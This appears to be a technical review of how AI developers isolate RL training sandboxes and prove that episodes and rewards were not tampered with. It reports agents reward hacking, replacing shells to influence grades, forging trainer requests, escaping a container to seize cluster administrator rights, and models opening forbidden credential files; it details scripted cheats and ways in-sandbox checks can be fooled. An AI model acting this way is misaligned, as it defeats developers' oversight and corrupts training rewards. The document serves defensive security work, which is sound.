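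Huang and colleagues describe the two densities as demonstrated levels, not hard limits, so fewer machines might be enough. Normal use is less dense. On one sampled day, the peaks on one machine were 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs, a ratio of two to one instead of four to one. Those peaks depend on demand as well as capacity, so it is uncertain how much more capacity a microVM uses than a container.

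Much of a microVM's overhead is memory. A microVM may keep its own copy of files that the host has already loaded, and it doesn't automatically return memory it has stopped using. In one test by DeepSeek, letting microVMs share a single copy of their read-only files cut peak memory use by 40%.

MicroVMs also start more slowly than containers on DSec, but startup time depends on how they are created. Yan and colleagues tested CubeSandbox, an open-source system from Tencent Cloud that restores microVMs from saved snapshots. Its median creation time was 0.08 seconds, compared with 2.18 seconds for a somewhat larger Sandman container. CubeSandbox was less reliable under load, delivering 7,740 working sandboxes in a burst of 10,000 requests, while Sandman delivered all 10,000. The comparison favours Sandman because its developers had tuned it more than CubeSandbox and had to turn off CubeSandbox's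 readiness check.

Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes in three of their training campaigns cost only 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. If microVMs doubled that cost, the increase would be at most 4% of the GPU bill. It might be smaller, because a microVM's extra memory might fit within memory that is already reserved but unused. Sandman reserves all the memory each sandbox requests, usually 8 gigabytes, but a sample of sandboxes used only 1.9% of their reservations.

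### Crashes and file damage on DSec

DeepSeek's experience shows why a container's neighbours need protection even when the policy isn't targeting them. The text search that crashed a kernel on DSec was an ordinary command. In another case, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a separate target machine but ran the attack commands in its own container and crashed the kernel there. A third agent ran a command that prints the same line forever. DSec recorded the output for the trainer to read later, and tens of gigabytes accumulated in storage.

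A microVM would have confined each kernel crash to the sandbox that caused it. It would not have prevented the flood of output, because the recording system has to accept what any sandbox prints. A limit on recorded output, which Sandman's command server has, solves that problem with less overhead.

Agents looking for answers on DSec searched its logs and also tried to send requests forged to look like the trainer's to the component that runs their commands. Some tried to replace the shell program, which that component also uses, to bypass checks or insert commands into later sessions.

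DeepSeek responded with AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files and communication channels a program may use, even when the program has administrator rights. One agent then tried to bypass the restrictions with an obscure file-system operation that swaps the contents of two files. The attempt damaged the file system's records and forced the file system to shut down.

Huang and colleagues say these restrictions address only part of the problem and do not prevent commands from triggering kernel bugs. Stronger isolation would not protect the logs and the command component, which are inside the sandbox, so an agent in a microVM could search them just as easily. DeepSeek needs both kinds of protection, but it doesn't report how often any of these incidents happened, so it is hard to say which deserves more effort.

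### What five developers chose, and why

The strongest evidence against relying on a shared kernel comes from the July incident at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents found that the machine running one of the package mirror's containers had a recent, publicly known kernel flaw. OpenAI reports that the agents adapted a published exploit, broke out of the container, took control of the machine and then gained administrator rights over the cluster. Prompt updates might have prevented the escape, but agents had also found several previously unknown flaws in the mirror, so updates alone are not a dependable defence.

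The container in that attack belonged to the mirror, so putting only the sandboxes in microVMs would have left this route open. A service that sandboxes can reach needs isolation at least as strong as theirs.

The next day, OpenAI began requiring microVMs for all workloads in its research container service. Its August plan requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code, alongside the two layers of network controls. In the plan, OpenAI assumes that agents may take over a workload, a service or a machine. Few or no routes out should remain even if they take over a whole cluster.

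The table sets OpenAI's choice beside those of four other developers.

| Developer | Sandbox | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Four backends, chosen by task | No single type suits every task at an acceptable cost |
| Amazon | Containers on a shared kernel | MicroVMs and gVisor are hard to fit into its existing cluster |
| InfiX AI | One microVM per task | Untrusted code must not affect the host or other episodes |
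| General Reasoning | gVisor | The policy has administrator rights and may use anything it can reach |
| OpenAI | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code | Agents broke through several layers in July |

Amazon's reasons are practical. A microVM needs either a whole physical server or nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another). gVisor fits poorly with Sandman's network filter, and Yan and colleagues have not measured its overhead. They explicitly do not claim protection against a malicious co-tenant, meaning a workload that attacks others on the same machine.

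The policy could be that malicious co-tenant. Its commands run with administrator rights inside the container, and Sandman doesn't filter their requests to the kernel. Sandman also doesn't use a user namespace, a Linux feature that gives the container's administrator only an ordinary user's rights outside it. Amazon could probably add both protections without changing tier, but it would have to check which tasks they break.

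The risk also depends on the model. Amazon's measured training runs used bug-fixing tasks and a model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. A shared kernel is defensible for that work, but would be hard to defend for a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

*InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a model with 209 billion parameters, describes the simplest arrangement, in which every task runs in its own microVM from the sandbox company E2B, with separate network rules and isolated credentials. InfiX AI created just over 100,000 sandboxes during training and evaluation, fewer than a single DSec unit typically creates in an hour, so fitting many sandboxes onto each machine mattered much less. The report includes no test of the isolation.

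### General Reasoning's trusted base

Zarov and colleagues let up to nine agents work together in one sandbox with a shared administrator shell, where they can alter even the program that runs their commands. General Reasoning therefore trusts nothing inside the sandbox. It trusts only gVisor's kernel, the server that holds the reference answers, and outside services such as the network proxy.

The choice of sandbox also helps the grader detect tampering. The server compares the compiler's files and the graded inputs with a list made during setup, which includes each file's change time. On Linux, an administrator can reset a file's modification time but can falsify its change time only by altering the system clock. General Reasoning withholds the privilege to do that, so the comparison reveals a replaced file. The server repeats the comparison after grading, before it gives any credit.

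Agents attacked the platform in 25 of General Reasoning's environments. In one hacking exercise, they did so in 23 of 146 episodes. They tried to stop the program that runs their commands, shut down the sandbox's main process and moved system libraries. Each attempt ended only the agent's own episode, and Zarov and colleagues found no case in which an agent obtained credentials. These results are weak evidence for gVisor, because the same actions in an ordinary container would normally have stopped only that container.

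gVisor's kernel is now a single point on which much else depends. If an agent broke through it, the agent could reach the host. The reference answers would still be on another server, and the network rules would still apply outside the sandbox, so an escape would not by itself produce a reward.

### Separating the trainer from the sandbox

An escape is most dangerous if it leads to the trainer, which holds the model's weights and controls what gets reinforced. At DeepSeek, the trainer runs on GPU servers, while the sandboxes run on other machines in an isolated network. The only permitted path between them is the API server, which receives every request to create a sandbox or run a command. An agent that took over a sandbox machine would still have to attack the API server to reach the GPU servers.

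With DeepSeek-V4.1, DeepSeek also moved the agent loop, the program that passes commands and results between the model and its tools, from the GPU servers to DSec. Previously, when a more urgent job interrupted training, the loop stopped and DeepSeek had to reconstruct the episode from a log. Now a restarted job can reconnect to the loop. The drawback is that the loop runs in the same sandbox as the tools the policy uses. DeepSeek keeps the component that manages that sandbox in a different container, which limits what a policy could gain by altering the loop.

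InfiX AI likewise puts an intermediary between its sandboxes and its GPU servers, which are in different network domains. Amazon's sandboxes, by contrast, run on the training cluster's CPU machines, and the trainer's workers connect to them directly. Sandman's access tokens and network rules protect those connections, but a policy that escaped to the host would already be inside the training cluster.

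### Separating the work from the grading

On DSec, a typical episode runs setup, the agent's work and a final test in the same sandbox. Replacing the shell program was attractive because the agent could influence its own grade if the final test used the altered shell.

Sandman's second grading sandbox removes that opportunity for bug-fixing tasks. The method is harder to apply when the result is a running service or the state of a whole machine. In those cases, the grader can inspect the sandbox from outside, as General Reasoning's server does, or the platform can copy the relevant files into a new sandbox.

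A grading sandbox needs the same isolation tier as the agent's sandbox, because the tests run the agent's code. If a developer runs the agent in a microVM but tests its patch in an ordinary container, the microVM's protection doesn't extend to grading.

### Reusing a sandbox for another episode

SLSA's third build level requires a new environment for every build. DSec's function workers do not meet that requirement. Sandman's optional reuse of grading sandboxes is much more careful than DSec's approach, but it does not meet the requirement either.

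After each grading, Sandman checks a reusable sandbox against the baseline it recorded when it created the sandbox. If anything has changed, Sandman restores the sandbox or deletes it. It uses each sandbox at most eight times, and retires it early if a grade contradicts an earlier one for the same patch.

Yan and colleagues tested this check with planted leftovers, and it let no wrong grades through. The test covered only 86 tasks, so the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.4%. By default, the check skips shared memory and more deeply nested package files, and it never examines some kinds of file permission.

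A baseline can also be wrong from the start. During one training experiment, Sandman checked its reused sandboxes by grading patches again in new ones. The grades agreed in 3,642 of 3,646 cases. Three of the four disagreements came from one sandbox with an unexplained fault in its testing tool, and Sandman had deleted that sandbox before anyone could inspect it. If the fault was there when Sandman recorded the baseline, every restoration would have preserved it.

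A deliberate attack would be harder to detect than leftovers because the command server that makes the comparison runs inside the sandbox, alongside the policy's code. A patch that interfered with the server could hide its changes from the check, and the next policy to benefit would earn a reward for work it had not done. Yan and colleagues do not report such an attack.

Reusing grading sandboxes reduces sandbox use too little to justify much risk. Reuse created 29% fewer sandboxes per grading than preparing sandboxes in advance and using each one once, but reusable sandboxes sit idle between gradings. When Yan and colleagues replayed eight recorded workloads, creating each grading sandbox on demand used the least sandbox time.

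Developers who need faster grading can prepare unused sandboxes in advance. In Amazon's experiments, this cut the typical wait from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds but multiplied the reserved processor time by about 2.5. Restoring a microVM from a clean snapshot could be as fast without idle sandboxes, if developers can make it reliable.

Function workers are the hardest case because a programming puzzle may run in less than a second, so creating a container for each attempt could take longer than running the puzzle. DeepSeek has not reported one job affecting another's result, but Sandman's test with planted leftovers showed that simple cleaning can fail badly.

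### A rule for choosing a tier

None of these developers has published a general rule for choosing a tier. The rule proposed here draws on their choices and failures, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It starts with the type of task.

| Task | Minimum tier |
|---|---|
| Short program, no shell | New container for each episode, with reused workers only for code the developer wrote |
| Bug fix or similar shell task | New container, on machines that only this training run uses |
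| Long task with administrator rights | gVisor or a microVM |
| Finding or exploiting security flaws | MicroVM in a separate cluster |
| Android, desktop or graphics software | Full virtual machine |

Three conditions can raise the minimum:

1. If the model, or a close relative, has exploited a real software flaw in any test, every sandbox should have its own kernel, whatever the task.
2. If the sandbox has any route to the internet, including one through a package mirror, it should also have its own kernel. The service that provides the route needs equally strong isolation.
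3. If the machine holds a credential that works elsewhere, the developer should remove it. If that is impossible, the sandboxes belong in a separate cluster where the credential gives access to nothing important.

In every tier, the trainer, the reference answers and the network rules stay outside the sandbox, and each episode starts in a new one.

For a small model that repairs Python libraries offline, the rule allows an ordinary container, which is close to what Amazon uses. OpenAI's spreadsheet task of 8 May shows why task type alone is not enough to choose the isolation tier. The table would assign that task a container, but its sandbox could reach a package mirror with a route to the internet, so the second condition requires a microVM. That condition also requires strong isolation for the mirror, where the later escape took place.

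The first condition is the hardest to apply because a model's abilities grow during training. A model that starts training in containers may learn to exploit a flaw halfway through the run. Developers should therefore choose the isolation tier for the most capable model they expect at the end of the run, and test intermediate versions.

For a frontier developer, nearly every task will meet the first condition. Using microVMs for everything, as OpenAI did on 20 July, is then simpler than sorting tasks and risking putting one in the wrong tier. The cheaper tiers make most sense for small models, or for very large numbers of simple tasks on a system as dense as DSec.

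Moving to a stronger tier can also disable other protections, as when gVisor disabled General Reasoning's jail. After any change of tier, developers need to repeat the connection tests and the preflight check before resuming training.

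## Proof that environments and rewards were not tampered with, late 2026

Network rules and isolation limit what a policy can do, but they leave no evidence that they were in place during a particular episode. A developer may need that evidence months later to determine which rewards a newly discovered flaw affected.

Calling a reward genuine combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

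| Claim | Existing tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The image came from a reviewed definition | Signed build provenance, or an independent rebuild with the same digest | Whether the reviewers missed something |
| The sandbox that ran used that image and the declared rules | Measured boot and hardware attestation, plus a connection test | Changes after startup |
| The record of the episode is complete and unaltered | A log signed outside the sandbox | Whether the signer was honest |
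| The reward follows from that record | A deterministic grader that anyone can run again | Whether the grader measures the right thing |

Evidence that supports one claim about a trained network may not support another. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, a study from the company PARRAWA AI, Liu (2026) trained eight small networks to balance a pole on a cart and extracted rules describing what each network did in which situation. The rule sets overlapped substantially, but in new situations the networks chose the same action, out of two, only 51% of the time, about as often as chance.

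An image's origin is the easiest of the four claims to support, because software developers already use signed provenance and independent rebuilds. But this evidence doesn't show that the build definition is sound, so someone still has to review it. SWE-Gym's images would have passed a provenance check even though each repository's history contained the fix, because the published scripts copied that history. And if an agent prepared an environment interactively and saved it as a snapshot, as at DeepSeek, the provenance has no build definition to refer to.

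### Attesting the machine that ran

A valid image in storage doesn't prove that a sandbox started from it. An intruder with an administrator's password could start a different image and report the expected digest. Hardware attestation makes this harder because the processor signs a report of what it loaded. The report relies on measured boot, in which the machine hashes each piece of software as it starts.

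Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, explain how this works in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host cannot read it. For a training sandbox, the process would be as follows:

1. The developer builds the image and calculates the measurement that a correct start should produce, known as the reference value.
2. As the virtual machine starts, a security processor hashes the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the other software, and combines the hashes into one measurement.
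3. The control plane sends the machine a random number. The machine returns a report containing the measurement and that number, signed with a key built into the hardware. An old report would contain the wrong number.
4. The control plane checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the reference value. If they match, it sends the task.

Measured boot usually combines the hashes of the components it loads in a chain, m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(component)), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Each value depends on the one before it, so changing, adding or reordering any component changes the final measurement. Software that loads later cannot undo an earlier entry.

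The report also has a field for data that the machine supplies. Arko and Asad's build system, Kettle, puts the digest of the build's SLSA provenance there, so the hardware's signature covers the provenance too. A training sandbox could supply a digest of the task, the egress policy and the episode number. That would tie the declared egress policy to the episode, but would not show that anything enforced it. The proxy and firewall run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's measurement doesn't cover them. They would need their own reports, and the developer would still need a connection test.

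Hardware attestation already works for ordinary software builds. In *Hardware-Attested Nix Builds*, Arni (2025) announced what may be the first such build with the package manager Nix, and wrote that even full control of the build company's servers would not be enough to forge the evidence.

Someone still has to know the correct reference value. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce such systems, points out that auditing and compiling the source to obtain this value takes more expertise than most users have. An AI developer that builds its own images can obtain it more easily, but DeepSeek's containers used more than 100,000 task workspaces in one week, and it would be hard to manage a separate reference value for each. It would be simpler to measure one common base system and have it record the digest of every workspace it loads.

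The strength of the evidence also depends on who owns the machine. Arko and Asad exclude invasive physical attacks by whoever hosts the hardware, and an AI developer with its own data centre is the host. Attestation can protect such a developer against a stolen administrator account, but it is less convincing to an outsider who distrusts the developer.

### SLSA's draft for build environments

SLSA's draft *Build Environment track*, which has three levels above zero, would require these techniques. The existing Build levels assume that the platform is trustworthy and require no evidence about the state of its machines.

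| Level | Evidence | Tampering it addresses | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signed provenance for the image, which the platform checks before starting it | Changes to the image during distribution | The build platform and its cloud provider |
| 2 | A signed measurement of the machine after it starts | Tampering through the build platform's control plane | The cloud provider |
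| 3 | A measurement signed by the hardware, covering the host as well | Tampering through the host's software | The chip maker and the software in the image |

At level 2, the program that runs the build must also sign a statement linking the machine's measurement to the build number. In training, such a statement could link a measurement to an episode.

The track is still a draft, and SLSA's current version, 1.2, does not include it. In late November 2026, SLSA still described the track's requirements as "subject to significant change". The scope of level 3 is also unclear. In the October draft, the explanation of level 3 describes evidence of integrity for the environment's whole lifetime, but the detailed requirements cover only checks before the build starts. SLSA's April preview had added the word "execution" to the name of level 3, but the October draft does not include it.

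The draft does not cover training, and parts of it would be awkward to apply there. It is written for machines that boot, whereas a container is a process on its host and has no boot of its own. The software that starts containers might therefore need changes before it could check each image and sign a measurement. A microVM fits the draft better, unless the platform restores it from a snapshot, which skips the boot. Training runs are also spread across many machines, and the draft's section on distributed builds is still empty.

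### Changes after startup

A measurement at startup records the software at that moment. Encrypted memory then stops the host from altering the machine, but does not restrict the programs inside it. The SLSA draft assumes full trust in the image's software and in anything installed later, and warns that malicious software with privileged access might get around the protections. A policy with administrator rights has that access, and could replace the compiler right after the machine produced a correct report.

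SLSA may add a fourth level that checks integrity during the build. *Attestable Build Chain* (Muto and Suzaki, 2026) proposes attesting a build's execution as well as its environment. However, a policy's commands, unlike a build's steps, are not known beforehand, so there is no expected sequence to compare them with.

*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) separates the build from the program that observes it. On a protected machine, a small trusted program hashes the source code, runs the build in an inner sandbox and hashes the result. The sandbox stops the build from altering the trusted program. The hardware then signs both hashes together with a startup measurement that identifies the trusted program. In training, the policy's commands would run in the inner sandbox while the trusted program recorded the episode.

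In Hugenroth and colleagues' tests, this added 42 seconds to startup and about 14% to build time, or up to 68% with hardened inner sandboxes. An average training run on Sandman creates about 26,000 sandboxes, so a 42-second delay for each would total about 300 machine-hours. DeepSeek runs many containers inside one larger virtual machine, which would reduce the total delay because the virtual machine would start and produce its report only once for all of them. But the containers would share a kernel with the program that records them, so a policy that exploited a kernel flaw could falsify the records.

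### Why a check inside the sandbox proves little

Without a protected observer, a developer might check for changes from inside the sandbox at the end of an episode. This check is unreliable if the policy has administrator rights, because it depends on the sandbox's own shell, file-listing tool and hash program, which the policy could have replaced with versions that report the original values.

Zarov and colleagues rejected two ways around this. Hashing the checking tools first doesn't help, because another tool in the same sandbox has to calculate the hashes. Uploading a new checker doesn't help either, because the policy controls the shell that runs it and can put the clean files back while the check is running.

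General Reasoning's server compares each file's change time with the one it recorded during setup, because the policy cannot set the system clock that supplies these times. Suppose the policy replaces the compiler at 10:05 and restores the original at 10:20. The contents match again, but the change time is now 10:20.

The server makes a new comparison at every grading call instead of storing an earlier verdict. It also measures again before blocking a submission, which reduces the risk of rejecting honest work.

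The comparison runs outside the sandbox, but the list of files still comes from tools inside it. A policy that replaced several of those tools together could therefore hide all the changes. General Reasoning's controlled build has the same weakness. Reading the disk from the host, without using any program in the sandbox, would be a more complete solution.

A check inside the sandbox can also miss problems outside it. *SaltBench* (2026), a protocol for testing agents on machine-checked software, allows a run to start only after every sandbox probe has passed with the current version of the run's script. One probe tried to read stored credentials through the shell, and the sandbox correctly blocked it. But the probe did not try the agent's file-reading tool, which ran outside the sandbox, where the block didn't apply.

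### Recording an episode outside the agent's reach

*Signed RL Environments*, which Ghosh published in November 2026, describes a way to record each of an agent's actions as it happens. The harness, the program that runs the agent's commands, registers each command with a signer before running it and afterward adds the exit code, the output and a hash of every file in the workspace.

Network requests go to a proxy that Ghosh calls the egress door, which forwards nothing. The proxy has each request signed and then answers it. It can simulate delivering a chat message, supply a file that belongs to the task, or refuse the request. It always refuses if it can't get a signature. The agent can also use the task's services, such as a mock cloud, through their normal interfaces. These services run in separate containers and keep their own logs.

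A packet filter blocks all other traffic, and only a separate container has the privilege to change it. The agent cannot act until the filter's rules are in place. When the instructions forbid opening certain files, a sensor reports each time the kernel registers that one has been opened.

The signer and its key are on a network that the agent cannot reach. Each command or request enters the record before it takes effect, so the agent cannot remove it afterwards. At the end of the episode, the harness adds the final state of the services and closes the record.

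A verifier with no network connection then reads the record and a file that identifies the trusted signer. If any signature is invalid or the record has gaps, the reward is zero. Otherwise, the verifier scores each requirement as 0 or 1 and multiplies the scores, so a single broken requirement also makes the reward zero.

The verifier looks for the effects of the agent's actions, such as the kernel's report that a program opened a file. It ignores the agent's transcript, because the agent wrote it. It also doesn't search the commands for forbidden words, because an agent can take the same action with many different commands.

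For ordinary training, *What Broke & Why* recommends the simpler precaution of saving every episode with the version numbers of the reward code and of the parser that reads the model's output. A developer who finds an error in the reward code can then rescore the old episodes without rerunning them. This helps with honest mistakes, but without signatures it would not reveal that someone had altered the log.

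### Testing a grader with 40 scripted cheats

A sound record is of little use if the grader rewards cheating. Ghosh releases a task only after its grader scores every honest solution 1 and every scripted cheat 0. The scripts go through the same harness as a model's commands.

Ghosh provides 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats for two jobs. In the first job, the agent writes a small library and reports its test results. One of the tests fails on every correct solution, so an honest agent has to report a failure. The 22 cheats for this job include faking test runs and altering tests. In the second job, the agent replaces a leaked key in a mock cloud. The 18 cheats for this job include sending the new key out in encoded form and trying to stop the file sensor.

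Most of the cheats do the whole job correctly and add one violation, so a score of 0 on these shows that the grader caught the violation and did not just reject unfinished work. The two honest solutions to each job use different methods, which makes it less likely that the grader accepts only one approach.

The graders needed several repairs. One cheat wrote the new key backwards into a script and scored 1 until Ghosh extended the search for secrets. On 22 November a reviewer found that the library's author could hard-code the order of a visible list without being caught. Ghosh responded to such discoveries by adding scripted cheats or tests and releasing corrected versions of the tasks.

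Other developers could use this gate without adopting signed records, since it needs only a way to replay scripts and a grader to score them. It would naturally extend Sandman's preflight check, which tests only the reference patch and an empty one.

### The credential task

In the credential task, the instructions forbid the agent from opening two locations that hold other services' secrets. Ghosh ran three Claude models on the task, eight times each, then repeated the test with one paragraph added to the instructions. The table shows the number of episodes in which the agent broke the rule.

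| Model | Original instructions | Rule restated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The violations occurred when agents searched the whole workspace for the leaked key, often as a last check that no copy remained. The search opened every file, including a forbidden one. Some agents filtered that file out of the results, apparently taking the rule to mean that they must not display its contents. The searches did not change the final state of the task's services, so a grader that examined only that state would have missed the violations.

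In training, such a grader would have given these episodes the same reward as episodes that followed the rule, if the rest of the work was correct. The reward would not have trained the policy to stop breaking the rule.

The added paragraph restated the rule when agents were about to make their final search. It also listed the files they could search and explained that filtering the output did not make a search acceptable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reminder's timing from that of its wording. The overall difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0001), but with only eight episodes per model, Haiku's result is the only one that is significant on its own.

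### What the signed record depends on

The evidence for Ghosh's method is still limited. It comes from one author at a small company, and the release contains only three tasks, including the credential task with the extra paragraph. In 127 further episodes on eight harder tasks, seven of them unreleased, Claude Opus 5.5 took no shortcut that a grader would have rewarded. If those episodes were independent, the result would still be compatible with a shortcut rate of up to about 2.3%. Ghosh does not report training a policy in these environments, and warns that such a policy might find holes that ordinary episodes do not reveal.

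The design also assumes that the agent lacks administrator rights, because the file sensor runs in the agent's own container and an agent with those rights might be able to stop it. The harness ends all the agent's processes after each command, so it would not work with Sandman's persistent shell. Every episode also needs three extra containers, for the signer, the door and the packet filter, which would be a considerable burden at DeepSeek's scale.

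Trusting the record also requires trusting whoever runs the signer. The agent can't reach the signing key, but the developer can, and could sign a record of an episode that never took place. Liu explains that checking a log's hashes and replaying its steps can show that nobody edited it later, but not that the original record was true.

This is acceptable for a developer whose main concern is its own policy. To convince others, the developer could run the signer on an attested machine, which would show which signing program ran. It could also publish a digest of each day's records in a public log like Sigstore's. If anyone later rewrote the records, they would no longer match the published digest.

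### Re-checking a random sample

A developer who doesn't want to re-check every reward can check a random sample. Suppose someone has tampered with a fraction p of the episodes, and a re-check always reveals it. The probability that a sample of n episodes contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

If the fraction is 1 in 10,000 and the developer re-checks 30,000 episodes, np is 3 and the probability is about 95%. In general, the number of re-checks needed for a 95% chance is 3 divided by the suspected rate. That means 3,000 re-checks for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3 million for a rate of 1 in a million, which is about the number of sandboxes one DSec unit serves in a day.

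A sample of 30,000 episodes is realistic, since Zarov and colleagues covered between 10,000 and 100,000 in each round of their audit. If the sample contains no tampering, the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes were tampered with. A run of 3 million episodes could still contain almost 300 false rewards.

Sampling saves less work in a small run. If three of 26,000 episodes were affected, the developer would have to re-check about 63% of the run for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

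The required sample size also depends on how often the re-check detects tampering, and it doubles if the re-check does so only half the time. If someone falsified the record, recalculating the reward from it would give the same false answer every time, and no sample would be large enough. The developer should choose the sample after the records are final, so that nobody can alter only the episodes that won't be checked.

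Rerunning the tests can also produce false alarms. Sandman's re-checks of its reused sandboxes disagreed with the first grade in 4 of 3,646 cases. At that rate, 30,000 re-checks would produce about 33 disagreements from ordinary faults, alongside about 3 cases of tampering. Recalculating a reward from a signed record avoids most of these false alarms because the calculation is deterministic.

Developers can add targeted checks to the random sample. Rare successes are especially worth checking because GRPO gives them the most influence. Zarov and colleagues reconstructed the work behind the three best scores in each environment. They also looked for large clusters of episodes with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning credit.

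### From episodes to weights

After finding false rewards, a developer needs to know which models learned from them. This requires a record of which episodes contributed to each checkpoint (a saved version of the weights). OpenAI faced a similar question about the model it had trained while its agents' message board existed.

Liu's system keeps part of such a record by storing a hash of the weights before and after every update. The entries form a chain like that of measured boot, so a change to an old entry alters every later hash. An early version included a counter that had no effect on training, which gave identical updates different hashes. Liu has tested the system only with very small networks on two simple control tasks.

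Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system that keeps signed records of a model from its data through training to release, using attested hardware and a public log. They tested it by fine-tuning two existing language models, not by training an agent in sandboxes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a calculation without revealing its private inputs. These could show an outsider which data batches and updates a developer used.

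A single reinforcement learning episode can come from several versions of the policy. In General Reasoning's training, for example, episodes in progress when the weights change continue with the new weights. A complete record therefore has to list every policy version that contributed to an episode.

The table below sketches a statement that a trainer could sign after each update. The format is an untested proposal, and the values are invented. It follows SLSA in identifying inputs and outputs by digest.

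| Part | Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Run and update number | Run 412, update 187 | Gives the order of updates |
| Update | Weights before and after | Digests 7c1e… and a93b… | Identifies the checkpoints |
| Update | Trainer | Digest of the training code, and a hardware report | Shows which program made the update |
| Update | List of episodes | One digest covering 32 entries | Reveals later changes to the list |
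| Update | Previous statement | Digest 51d0… | Reveals a missing or reordered update |
| Episode | Task, image, grader and egress policy | Four digests | Finds episodes that used a faulty component |
| Episode | Sandbox machine and shared services | Machine 88, package store 14 | Finds episodes affected by a break-in |
| Episode | Start and finish | 10:02 and 10:19 | Finds episodes during an incident |
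| Episode | Policy versions | After updates 185 and 186 | Shows which weights chose the actions |
| Episode | Signed record | Digest e2f7… | Lets an investigator re-check the reward |
| Episode | Reward and GRPO weighting | 1 and +2.6 | Indicates the episode's influence |

The trainer would produce one digest for the whole list by hashing the episode entries in pairs, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remained. Proving that a particular episode is on the list would then take 5 hashes for a list of 32 entries and 15 for a list of 32,768. The digests of 3 million episode entries would occupy about 96 megabytes. The full records would need far more storage, and the developer would have to keep them for as long as any resulting model remained in use.

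Suppose a developer learns that its package store supplied an altered test tool between 9:00 and 17:00 one day. The developer searches for episodes that used the store during those hours and finds that update 187 was the first to include such an episode. The checkpoint from update 186 is the last one unaffected by this incident. The developer has to investigate all later checkpoints and any model that started from one of them or trained on their output.

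The weightings can help the developer decide where to look first. An episode with a weighting of zero had no direct effect, but the altered tool might have made all the rewards in its group equal and so removed a signal that the policy should have received. The search identifies only which models may have learned from the altered tool, so the developer would need to test their behaviour to find out what they learned.

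Confirming that the listed episodes produced the new weights is harder than confirming a reward. General Reasoning's trainer rounds some weights randomly when it saves them, so repeating an update would normally give a slightly different result. A developer could save the random seeds and repeat a few updates on identical hardware, but would have to trust the trainer for the rest. Running the trainer on attested hardware would strengthen the evidence. Spoczynski and colleagues cite one experiment in which protected hardware slowed the fine-tuning of language models by less than 10%, though the models were much smaller than 2026 frontier models.
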